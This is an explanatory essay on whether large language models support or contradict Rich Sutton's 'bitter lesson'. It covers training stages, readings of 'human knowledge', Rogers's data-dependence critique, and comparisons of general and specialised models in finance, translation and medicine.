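# Whether large language models vindicate or contradict the bitter lesson

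## What Sutton's essay claims and how a language model is trained

The bitter lesson is the thesis that, in artificial intelligence, general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The computer scientist Rich Sutton proposed it in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, dated 13 March 2019. By then he had spent decades on reinforcement learning, the training of systems by trial and error, and had co-written its standard textbook. Large language models, the networks behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, became prominent only later, and both defenders and critics of the thesis now cite them as evidence. These models apply one general procedure with enormous amounts of computation, but most of their knowledge comes from text that people wrote.

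### The essay

Sutton opens by claiming that seventy years of research show general methods which exploit computation to be "ultimately the most effective", by a wide margin. Such methods assume little about the domain and improve as computation grows. Sutton names two, search and learning. Search means working through many possible courses of action and comparing where they lead, and learning means adjusting a system's internal numbers based on data or results. The rival approach relies on knowledge that designers build into a system's rules, features or structure.

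Sutton supports his argument with four cases. In chess, the methods that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people did not play that way. The same pattern appeared in Go about twenty years later. Early programmers used human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and their work proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search at scale. Programs such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero also relied heavily on self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns from the results how good each position is.

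The other two cases are speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that infers a hidden sequence, such as the words, from an observed one, such as the sound. The statistical methods won, and deep learning later used even less human knowledge and even more computation, along with "huge training sets". In computer vision, researchers at first looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features. Modern networks build in only convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and a few assumptions about which changes to a picture leave its content the same.

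From these cases Sutton draws four numbered observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
3. In the long run it reaches a plateau and even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales computation through search and learning.

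The lesson is bitter because the winning approach defeats the one that researchers preferred.

Sutton explains these observations by Moore's law, or rather a generalised version of it in which the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. Most researchers work as if the available computation were constant, in which case using human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve performance. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available. In a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton assumed a doubling every 18 months, or about a hundredfold increase in ten years. If built-in knowledge lets a program manage with a tenth of the search, cheaper computation makes up that difference in about five years at Sutton's rate. The calculation holds only if the general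 method keeps improving with the extra computation, which is an empirical question in each domain.

Chess also supports Sutton's argument less clearly than his essay suggests. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on the essay that Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, examined roughly 200 million positions a second at its peak but evaluated them using about 8,000 features, many of which encoded expert knowledge. One feature adjusted the value of a rook behind a pawn that might capture another pawn, and Deep Blue's developers considered it critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen therefore calls the machine a hybrid. He also objects to Sutton's word "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred and so gives researchers little guidance. He guesses, without claiming evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware.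 These objections don't refute the long-run claim, since AlphaZero did later master chess without hand-made features, but they make the essay much less useful as advice for any particular year.

Sutton writes that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other, but in practice they tend to". He says this is because time spent on one is time not spent on the other, researchers become psychologically committed to their choice, and built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale. He repeated the point to Sequoia Capital, adding that prior knowledge and learning ought to be friends. A system that combines human knowledge with large-scale computation is therefore a counterexample only if it keeps its advantage as computation grows.

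Sutton ends the essay with advice on designing AI. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. They should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. He wants agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", because building in our discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works.

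Sutton later compressed the essay into a 26-word post. As he recalled it in the interview, his advice in the post was not to be distracted by human knowledge, as AI traditionally has been, and to focus on methods that scale with computation, such as search and learning. He added that the lesson leaves plenty of room for "fancy algorithms", provided they scale. When an interviewer suggested that the alternative he had in mind was methods that scale with data, Sutton replied that it was methods that scale with human input. This matters for language models because people wrote most of their training data.

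### From text to a base model

Training begins by cutting text into tokens, chunks that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the usual technique, byte-pair encoding, in which an algorithm builds the list of chunks from how often they occur in human writing. Linguists don't supply a grammar or a dictionary at this stage. The list typically has 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Each entry has a number, and the network receives only the numbers, which is why language models until recently miscounted the letter r in "strawberry".

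Pretraining then teaches the network a single task, to predict the next token from the tokens before it. The paper *RLP* (2025), which proposes adding a reward to this stage, traces the idea back to Claude Shannon's work of 1951 and describes it as still the standard objective. For each position in a text the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, depends on the probability p that the network gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens it is the average

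L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over all positions.

Suppose a network is trained on the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", with each word treated as one token. If the network has read the first five words and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the loss at that position is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. An algorithm then changes every adjustable number in the network slightly, in the direction that would lower the loss. If repeated training raises the probability to 0.80, the loss falls to about 0.22. If the sentence had ended with "Lyon", the same procedure would have raised the probability of "Lyon", because the loss measures only how well the network predicts the written text and has no term for truth, usefulness or good conduct.

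Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the scale of this training. Its developers published the data and code for every stage. Barolo notes that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually disclose little about the composition of their data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1 percent are from web pages, 13.6 percent from academic documents, 6.9 percent from computer code and only 0.04 percent from encyclopedic text.

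The developers started with 252.6 billion documents collected by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to about 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. An automatic classifier then graded the remaining documents for quality, which let the developers repeat the best pages up to seven times and drop the worst. They write no facts about the world into the network by hand, but they decide which human writing it is trained on and how often.

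Olmo 3's base model also goes through a later, much shorter training stage, which its developers call midtraining. It uses 100 billion tokens, more than half of them from sources that the developers label synthetic. Much of the synthetic material consists of questions, worked solutions and reasoning traces that other models generated, and some of it reworks human sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia. At this stage, then, Olmo 3 learns from human writing partly through other models' output.

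The result is a base model, which continues text and does not yet answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions in its training data usually come in series. The model has learned the answer, but its training so far has not made answering the most likely continuation.

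### Post-training and verifiable rewards

Post-training covers everything developers do to the base model after pretraining. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the network trains on instructions paired with good responses. As before, training raises the probability of each token in the example answer, but the text is different, so the model acquires a different habit. Many developers then use preference tuning. The model produces pairs of answers, and people choose the one they prefer, or a second network trained on such choices predicts which they would prefer. Training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

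Both stages depend on people's demonstrations or preferences. Verma fine-tuned a model on thousands of traces in which an expert used a search engine, found the results inadequate and searched again. On a real question, the model searched once, received mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned to imitate searching without learning when a second search is worthwhile. Verma concludes that perfect imitation can equal the demonstrator but cannot surpass them, a limit that more examples would not have removed.

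Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts at a task. A reward function scores each attempt, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely. The objective is to maximise the expected reward of the model's output, whereas fine-tuning maximises the probability of tokens that someone else supplied. A reward is verifiable if an automatic check computes it, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known result or running a program's tests.

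Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times. Two attempts reach the right answer and earn 1, and the other six earn 0, so the average is 0.25. In a common version of the method, each attempt is weighted by its difference from that average, so the correct attempts get +0.75 and the others −0.25. Nobody has shown the model how to solve the problem, and a successful attempt may use an approach that no demonstration contains. But if all eight attempts fail, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Verma therefore advises developers to fine-tune on examples first. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, and a language model gets that initial ability largely from human text.

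Ettinger and colleagues trained one variant of Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without first fine-tuning it on examples. This removed one stage of imitation but not all of it, because the base model had already been trained on instructions and reasoning traces during midtraining.

An automatic check doesn't guarantee a good target either. In one of Verma's runs, the check measured something other than what Verma wanted, so the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.

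The stages differ, then, in what they take from people:

| Stage | What the network trains on | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, papers, code, some model-written text | Nearly all of the original text, and its selection |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | The examples, directly or through another model |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of answers that models wrote | The judgement of which is better, directly or through another model |
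| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | The model's own attempts | The choice of tasks and the check, often with reference answers |

Only the last stage comes close to running on computation alone, and even there people decide what counts as success. That stage is also a small part of training, at least in Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues put the base model's share of all computation at over 90 percent. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took roughly 56 days, about 47 for the base model and 9 for all of post-training. Laboratories that do not publish their recipes may divide the work differently.

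Whether language models support or contradict the bitter lesson depends partly on how one reads Sutton. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading, that scale is all one needs, from a "soft" one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. She then asks whose knowledge is at issue. There is no ready answer in Sutton's essay for a network that learned from billions of other people's documents. Sutton himself counts language models as both a positive and a negative example.

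The other question is about the norms a network learns along with facts. Human writing reflects standards of conduct and communication, such as honesty, fairness and legibility, and a network that learns to predict the writing picks up some of them. If built-in knowledge tends to be displaced as computation grows, does further training on rewards also displace the norms a model learned from text, or does the lesson not apply to them?

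## What counts as human knowledge in the bitter lesson

People who argue over language models and the bitter lesson use the phrase "human knowledge" for three things. One is the knowledge that designers build into a system. Another is the knowledge in training data, which comes from whoever wrote the text, labelled the picture or played the game. The third is the judgement developers use to decide which data a system should learn from and which tasks it should practise. A large language model has little built-in knowledge, but it has absorbed a vast amount from data, and its developers put a lot of judgement into choosing that data.

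Older systems mixed these too, including the chess machine in Sutton's first example. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that they created and tuned the large majority of the machine's evaluation features and weights by hand. Deep Blue also drew on a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. In positions from the database, the program gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had chosen often, recently or with success, and it sometimes played such a move without searching. Four grandmasters wrote a separate opening book of about 4,000 positions and favoured openings that the machine played well.

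It is hard to say how much of Deep Blue's victory came from computation, because its built-in knowledge grew at the same time. The 1996 version had 216 chess chips and about 6,400 features, and it lost to Kasparov 4–2. The 1997 version had 480 faster chips and over 8,000 features, and it won 3.5–2.5. Campbell and colleagues considered the machine's search acceptable after the first match and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation function. There is some evidence in favour of learning over human judgement, since an automated tool showed that the team had set its weights for the pawns sheltering the king systematically too low.

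### Two readings of the essay

The bitter lesson can be read narrowly, as concerning only built-in knowledge, or widely, as concerning any lasting dependence on human knowledge, including knowledge that a system learns from data. Sutton's essay contains support for both readings.

The narrow reading fits most of Sutton's essay. The mistake he warns against is "building in how we think we think", and the people who make it are researchers with theories about their own minds. Someone who posts a recipe on a website isn't promoting such a theory or designing anything. Sutton also wants the search for good approximations to be "by our methods, not by us". Pretraining meets that condition because an algorithm, not the developers, finds the patterns in the text. He also mentions huge training sets as part of the success of speech recognition.

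The wide reading rests mainly on the end of the essay, where Sutton asks for agents that can discover things rather than agents that contain what people have discovered. A base model contains much of what people have discovered, regardless of who put it there. A defender of the narrow reading can reply that Sutton's next sentence is about "building in our discoveries", so even the ending is about design. But Sutton's reason there is that doing so makes it harder to see how discovery works, and that reason applies to data as well. When a language model produces a correct proof, its developers often can't easily tell whether it worked the proof out or had read something very close to it.

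In recent years Sutton has leaned towards the wide reading. Interviewed in September 2025 by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, he called language models a way of using massive computation but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He made a similar point in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, where he described his aim as an agent's mind that "contains nothing specific to the world" and learns from experience, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). The untrained network behind a language model comes close to that description, but the base model plainly does not, so whether language models meet Sutton's standard depends largely on whether one applies it before or after training.

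Sutton's later remarks show what he now believes, but they don't establish what his 2019 historical argument supports. Determining that requires applying both readings to particular systems. The table shows whether each system's human knowledge is the kind the lesson warns against.

| Case | Form of the human knowledge | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's evaluation function | Features and weights set by hand | Yes | Yes |
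| Convolution in vision networks | An assumption about images, in the network's structure | Yes, but very little | Yes, but very little |
| Cyc, a database of common sense | Facts entered by hand | Yes | Yes |
| Speech recognisers | Transcripts of recordings | No | Yes |
| Image classifiers trained on ImageNet | Labels on photographs | No | Yes |
| Language models trained on raw web text | The text itself | No | Yes |
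| Language models trained on text chosen to raise a benchmark score | The text, and the developers' choice of it | Disputed | Yes |

### Hand-entered facts, convolution and human labels

Cyc is the clearest case of built-in knowledge, and it is useful to compare with language models because both can contain the same knowledge. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to write down common sense in a form a computer could reason with. In his 1995 report, *CYC*, he wrote that the project had so far taken a person-century of work and produced about a million handcrafted axioms. That is an average of 10,000 axioms per person-year, or about 40 per working day. Cyc's software inferred millions more from them, so computation multiplied the human effort, but cheaper computation could not make people write axioms any faster.

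Suppose Cyc holds the axiom that birds have wings, and a language model has learned the same fact from thousands of sentences about birds. On the wide reading, both systems contain a human discovery, and it hardly matters how they got it. The narrow reading distinguishes them because Cyc's staff had to formulate each fact, while a language model's developers can train on a million more pages without reading them. The narrow reading also fits the essay's economic argument better, since pretraining can use more computation without a matching increase in the developers' work, at least until good text runs short.

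Sutton's older essay *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) makes the two systems look more alike. He argued that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. Cyc could store the claim that birds have wings but could not check it, so people had to find the errors, and the system could grow no larger than they could monitor. He applied the same test to Deep Blue. Its search confirmed that a move led to a good position, but the machine could not assess the "human-tuned" function that defined a good position. A base model has Cyc's problem on this test, because pretraining compares its predictions with what people wrote rather than with the things they wrote about.

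Convolution is hard to classify under any sharp rule about what counts as human knowledge. It builds in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture, which is a symmetry. Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, yet he presents convolutional networks as a success because they build in so little else. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson*, a reply published about a week after Sutton's essay, that making a network learn this symmetry from examples would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. Nielsen likewise describes attempts at image recognition with fully generic networks as closer to stunts than to the state of the art. Sutton's approval of convolutional networks makes sense only if the lesson allows designers to build in some knowledge, and concerns how much they build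 in and whether it later hinders progress.

Speech and vision are a more serious problem for the wide reading, which treats all reliance on human knowledge as the mistake. Sutton counts both as wins for computation, yet the winning speech recognisers trained on recordings that people had transcribed, and the winning image classifiers trained on collections such as ImageNet, whose photographs people had sorted into categories. On the wide reading, the winning systems in half of Sutton's historical cases made the mistake he warns against.

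A defender of the wide reading can say that the essay describes a trend towards relying less on human knowledge. Sutton writes that deep learning relied "even less" on it than earlier statistical methods did, so a speech recogniser can beat its predecessors and still lose to a system that needs no transcripts. Language models fit this trend too, because they need far less expert knowledge of language than the systems they replaced, and nobody had to write a grammar for them. On this defence, language models support the lesson today, and a defender can only predict that they will lose to methods that rely less on human knowledge.

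Another answer depends on what a label contains. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that the goal was easy to quantify in Sutton's four fields: games have clear winners, speech can match a written text, and people can easily annotate most subjects in pictures. One could therefore treat a label much like the rule for checkmate, which defines success but leaves the system to work out how to achieve it. The label "dog" on a photograph doesn't explain how to recognise a dog, whereas web text includes explanations, proofs and advice, from which a model can learn methods as well as answers. The wide reading would then allow people to state the goal but not to supply the solution.

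Brooks argues that labelling training data also builds human knowledge into a network. He cites a self-driving network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People avoid this error because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red under very different lighting, an ability called colour constancy. Engineers could build a stage for colour constancy into the network or label enough pictures for the network to learn it. Brooks considers the labelling "just as much building knowledge in" and calls it sleight of hand to pretend otherwise.

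He is right that the human work has moved rather than disappeared, but the two jobs require different knowledge. To build the colour stage, an engineer needs a correct theory of how an object's colour relates to the pixels in a camera. A labeller only needs to recognise a stop sign, and the label records that ability without any theory of how it works. Sutton's complaint was about engineers building in their beliefs about how people do such tasks, because those beliefs are often wrong or too simple.

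Ordinary text contains both. A conversation on a web forum shows how people use grammar, though few of them could state its rules, and a model learns grammar from it much as a classifier learns to recognise dogs. A chemistry textbook sets out what chemists have concluded. The defence of human labels therefore applies far better to a language model's fluency than to its knowledge of chemistry, which is closer to what Lenat's staff typed into Cyc.

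The defender could also drop speech and vision and support the wide reading with games alone. That would be consistent but leave little evidence. Deep Blue relied on thousands of hand-made features, so the clear examples would be programs such as AlphaZero, which learned by self-play from only the rules. A general law about seventy years of AI would then depend on a few board games and video games in which a computer can generate unlimited practice.

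### Rogers's human knowledge loophole

Anna Rogers, a natural language processing researcher, bases her argument on this difference between games and language. She doubts that many researchers in her field seriously hold the "hard" reading, that scale is enough. She points out that language models still state falsehoods, rely on spurious patterns and fail to separate instructions from the text they are processing, which leaves them open to attack. So she turns to the "soft" reading, about the historical record, and asks whether language models succeeded without human knowledge.

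Neither of Rogers's readings quite matches Sutton's position. He isn't committed to the hard reading, because he leaves plenty of room for clever algorithms, and the soft reading omits his claim about the future. A method can owe its success so far to human knowledge and still lose its lead once computation becomes cheaper, so Rogers's evidence about how language models came to work can't by itself show how long they will stay ahead.

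Rogers next asks whose knowledge the lesson is about. Sutton writes of researchers and "their human knowledge of the domain". Rogers thinks this wording leaves a giant loophole for the handcrafted resources that go into training, because it counts knowledge that a researcher writes into a program but not knowledge that millions of other people write into web pages. She argues that people are the only possible source of high-quality language data. If the lesson is correct in general, this dependence ought to be a critical weakness of language models.

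On the narrow reading, this is the ordinary difference between a learning method and what it learns from, not a loophole. Every learning method needs data, and one that learns about people has to get information from people. Rogers herself concludes that the dependence is unavoidable wherever human knowledge is a big part of what one is modelling. But the lesson is about rival methods, and if every possible method for language depends on people, that dependence can't explain why one would lose to another. Sutton does have a rival in mind, learning from experience, which could include experience of talking to people. Rogers answers that developers have had good reasons to avoid reinforcement learning in the real world. A company that trained its customer service chatbot that way would expose its customers to the chatbot's errors.

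Rogers thinks readers of the essay were wrong to generalise from chess and Go. In a game, simulation produces data for free, researchers can choose which situations to learn from, and the information is uniform in quality. Text has to be written by someone, developers can train only on what exists, and the quality depends on what the writer stood to gain. In her view, scaling up language models has therefore increased their dependence on handcrafted knowledge while reducing researchers' control over it.

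The objection is that Sutton doesn't judge methods by the cost of their data. He counts systems that used transcripts and image labels as wins, though those weren't free either. Web text was in one respect cheaper than the labels, because people had already written it for other reasons. It does matter to Sutton's argument whether the supply of data grows with computation. Twice as much computation lets a Go program play about twice as many games against itself, but it doesn't make people write twice as many books. Restated in terms of supply, Rogers's contrast gives a reason to doubt that pretraining can keep improving the way self-play did, but it doesn't show that language models already contain the wrong kind of knowledge.

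Rogers argues that text written by other models doesn't remove the limit, because it improves form but not content. A model can generate more examples of summaries, which helps another model learn what a summary looks like, but it can't supply the facts that belong in them. Sutton's co-founder Khurram Javed reached a similar conclusion for a different reason, telling Sequoia Capital that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. When an interviewer suggested that the training loss could decide, he asked who would produce the data if all the engineers went on vacation. Rogers's claim seems too strong for mathematics and programming, since a proof can follow from known axioms without anyone having written it down, and a program can check it. The claim is much more plausible for facts about people, places and current usage, which nobody can derive from older text.

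### Choosing data as a way of building in knowledge

Finally, Rogers argues that developers' knowledge of the task still gets into the system, through the data rather than the code. Developers often run what she calls data ablations, comparing mixtures of training text and keeping the one that does best on benchmarks they picked in advance. She likens this to symbolic AI, except that programmers then wrote hundreds of patterns by hand, whereas developers now sample hundreds of examples of each pattern. If she is right, selected text is a problem for the narrow reading too, because that knowledge belongs to the people building the system.

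Rogers's most pointed example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. By her account, OpenAI had exclusive access to the data when it got its results, and the benchmark's creators did not disclose this. She allows that OpenAI may not have trained on the problems directly, but argues that even using them to guide its choice of other data would deliberately inject human-defined patterns. The example is weaker than it looks because access is not evidence of use. Rogers also acknowledges reports that Google's Gemini 3 did better without privileged access, though she distrusts benchmark results from closed systems in general.

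Selecting training data also requires much less knowledge than writing patterns by hand. A programmer has to know a rule for resolving pronouns to write it, but a developer who adds more novels to the training mixture because a reading test improves needs no theory of pronouns. The novels also contain many patterns that the developer has never noticed. Much of the selection is automatic, as with the classifier that graded documents for Olmo 3, and automatic selection can use more computation as it becomes available.

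People still choose the target, however, and here Rogers has the stronger argument. A classifier that grades documents needs a standard of quality, and a benchmark reflects someone's view of what a model should be able to do. When developers tune the data to a particular test, they use knowledge of that test much as Deep Blue's team used the games Kasparov had played in 1996. Choosing text for general quality is a weaker form of this. Whether either practice conflicts with the bitter lesson depends on whether its advantage lasts as computation grows, which Rogers does not measure.

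Rogers does give a reason to expect trouble. Language has a few very common patterns and a long tail of rare ones. Almost any large sample of text covers the common patterns, so developers don't need to define them. But Rogers argues that part of the tail will always stay out of reach, and since developers don't know which patterns they have missed, they have to fix failures one at a time. Hand-written rules had the same weakness, only worse, and a larger sample does cover more of the tail. Her stronger point is that the tail keeps changing, because people coin words, change their habits and learn new things. She concludes that language models will always need new contributions from people, and that the field should find ways to trace and reward them.

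## The case that language models vindicate the lesson

Someone who defends the bitter lesson can agree with Rogers that language models depend on people's writing and still count them as the lesson's greatest success. On this view, what matters is the work that researchers no longer have to do. The argument runs as follows:

1. Language processing once relied on linguistic knowledge that researchers built into their systems.
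2. One general procedure, scaled up, has replaced nearly all of it.
3. The improvement came largely from greater computation.
4. So general methods that exploit computation have again beaten methods that build in human knowledge.

The argument needs the narrow reading of "human knowledge", on which only what designers build in counts against a method.

Versions of this argument are common. Patel told Sutton that people use his essay to justify scaling up language models because they know of no other scalable way to turn "ungodly amounts of compute" into knowledge of the world. The writer Alberto Romero makes the claim in headlines such as "GPT-4: The Bitterer Lesson" and "Grok 3: Another Win For The Bitter Lesson", both of which Cook mentions in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist DeLong (2025) writes that combining computation with general methods "keeps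 winning", but asks which kinds of problem this holds for and what to do about the rest.

### From grammars to one pretrained model

Machine translation shows the change most clearly. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English using 250 words and six grammar rules. Later systems were far larger but followed a similar plan. A typical one looked up each word in a dictionary, parsed the sentence into a tree of phrases, rearranged the tree to suit the other language and then chose the right word endings. Linguists wrote much of this by hand, and each new pair of languages needed new rules. Other researchers recorded the meanings of words. The best-known result is WordNet, a database begun at Princeton in 1985, which sorts English words into more than 100,000 sets of synonyms and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of".

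Around 1990 a group at IBM tried to translate without the rules. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Given a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e that maximised

P(e) × P(f | e).

The first factor is the probability that someone would write the English sentence, which can be estimated from English text alone. The second is the probability of the French sentence given the English one, which the program estimated from the paired proceedings. Suppose the program is translating "Il a pris une décision". Because "pris" usually means "took", the paired text might give the French sentence a probability of 0.02 given "He took a decision" and 0.01 given "He made a decision". But if "He made a decision" is four times as common in English, with a probability of 0.0004 against 0.0001, the products are 0.000004 for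 "made" and 0.000002 for "took". The program therefore picks the idiomatic version without having been given a rule about which verb to use with "decision".

Sutton writes that statistics and computation came to dominate language processing "gradually over decades", and during that transition some statistical systems still relied on human knowledge of grammar. Many statistical parsers learned from the Penn Treebank, for which annotators had marked the grammatical structure of about a million words from the Wall Street Journal. Some researchers also added grammar back into statistical translation, sometimes with good results. From about 2014, neural translation dropped most of this. A single network took the source sentence as input and produced the translation token by token, and Google Translate began switching to such networks in 2016.

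These networks could still only translate. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, removed the need for a separate system for each task. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), about a hundred times as many as GPT-2 (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023, *BloombergGPT*). It could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The standard method for building a language model now uses neither a parser nor a database of word meanings.

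This history supports the first two premises well, but it supports the third less well because the amount of training text and the quality of the algorithms grew along with computation. Measurements of how prediction improves with scale are better evidence on the third premise, and so are comparisons between general and specialized models, though to a lesser degree.

### BloombergGPT against GPT-4

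In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the financial data company Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues wrote that "general models cannot replace" models made for one domain, citing earlier results in science and medicine. Slightly more than half of the model's training corpus, 363 billion tokens, was financial text such as news, company filings and web pages, from archives that Bloomberg's analysts had built up over forty years. The other 345 billion tokens came from public collections.

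Training on financial text helped BloombergGPT. On FiQA, which tests whether a model can tell if a news item or post is positive about a particular company or topic, it scored 75.1. BLOOM, a general model with more than three times as many parameters, scored 53.1.

*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) then tested GPT-4 on the same kinds of task without training it further. Each prompt described the task, usually with a few solved examples. The paper compared GPT-4's scores with those Bloomberg had published and with those of smaller models trained for a single task. The scores below are out of 100. The last row gives the share of correct answers, and the others give F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses.

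| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news sentences | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular company or topic | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Identifying relations between names in company filings | 46.9 | no result | 56.3 |
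| Answering linked questions about financial figures | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks they shared, including the linked questions, where it led by 33 points. A specialist model's lead can disappear quickly. On the headline task, BloombergGPT beat ChatGPT, which scored 74.8, but lost to GPT-4.

BloombergGPT's one win, on names, is weak evidence for financial training, since GPT-NeoX, a smaller general model, scored 61.0. The models trained for a single task are a stronger exception. The best system for finding names was a conditional random field, a statistical method from 2001 that labels the words of a sentence in sequence. It scored 82.7 after training on similar agreements but only 17.2 after training on general news, so its advantage depended on labelled examples from almost the same kind of document. BERT and Luke, smaller pretrained networks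 fine-tuned for the task, did best on headlines and relations.

The contest is more limited evidence for the bitter lesson than its popularity suggests, because both models learned by predicting the next token and neither contained rules about finance. Bloomberg specialised its model through the choice of training data, so the result shows that a general model can overtake one trained on text selected for a domain, but not that it can beat one with built-in knowledge. The reason for the defeat is also uncertain. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have won because it was larger, and that training on human preferences may have helped it answer questions. But OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or its training data, which could have included the public test questions.

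### Translation and medicine since 2025

The comparison has since become more favourable to general models in translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems, of which 36 were entries from research teams and the rest were language models and online services that the organisers tested themselves. The organisers chose difficult texts, and professional annotators marked the translation errors. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, beating the other systems in 14 language pairs. Dranch (2025), one of the organisers, reports in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that dedicated engines such as Google Translate and DeepL ranked below large language models on every task.

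That summary needs some qualification. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the earlier, provisional automatic scores. On these, one anonymised online service narrowly beat GPT-4.1 in Egyptian Arabic and beat it more clearly in Bhojpuri. Automatic scores can mislead, however. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation system with only 7 billion parameters, came first on those scores in all but one language pair but did considerably worse when people judged it.

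Most of the specialist teams had also started from a language model, usually by fine-tuning one. The dedicated engines that language models displaced were mostly neural networks trained on translated text, so no system based on handwritten grammar was a serious competitor in 2025. The results support the second premise because they show one procedure serving many tasks better than a separate system for each.

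Size still matters a great deal. An automatic judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked strong general models such as GPT 5.5 near the top and small open ones near the bottom, although no human ratings were available to confirm the order. *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation* (2026) compares language models that run on a user's own machine with dedicated translation models. The local models scored lower in every target language on chrF++, a measure of overlap with a human translation. The best of them had 14 billion parameters, and in Italian it scored 2.6 points below a dedicated model with 1.3 billion. Some of the gaps on another measure, COMET, were too small to be significant. A defender of the lesson would expect specialised models to do better when computation is scarce, but the result also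 means that the general method does better only for those with enough computation to run it at scale.

Medicine is a harder case for the argument. In *HIVMedQA* (2025), a test of language models as aids to HIV clinicians, models fine-tuned on medical text generally did no better than general ones, except for Google's MedGemma, which often came second. But larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones, which counts against the third premise. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), American physicians who did not know which system had written each answer rated the specialised tool OpenEvidence as more accurate and more useful than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The questions came from OpenEvidence's users. An earlier evaluation had favoured the general models, using questions from a company's version of ChatGPT. Each kind of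 system did better on questions from its own platform, so neither result settles which is better.

Specialised medical products are often language models with additions. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one, Doctorina, as a clinical scaffold around underlying models, with separate components for reasoning and for talking to patients. It also cites an evaluation in which broadly similar clinical systems were modestly more accurate than plain models but used more than ten times as many tokens. Whether such scaffolding conflicts with the bitter lesson depends on whether it still helps as the underlying models improve, which a test at a single date can't show.

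### What Sutton grants

Sutton accepts much of the argument. He told Patel that AI researchers used to call search and learning "weak" methods because they used only general principles, while "strong" methods got their power from human knowledge. In his view, "the weak methods have just totally won". He also said he was surprised by how well neural networks handle language, which had seemed to him a different kind of problem, and he called the result gratifying.

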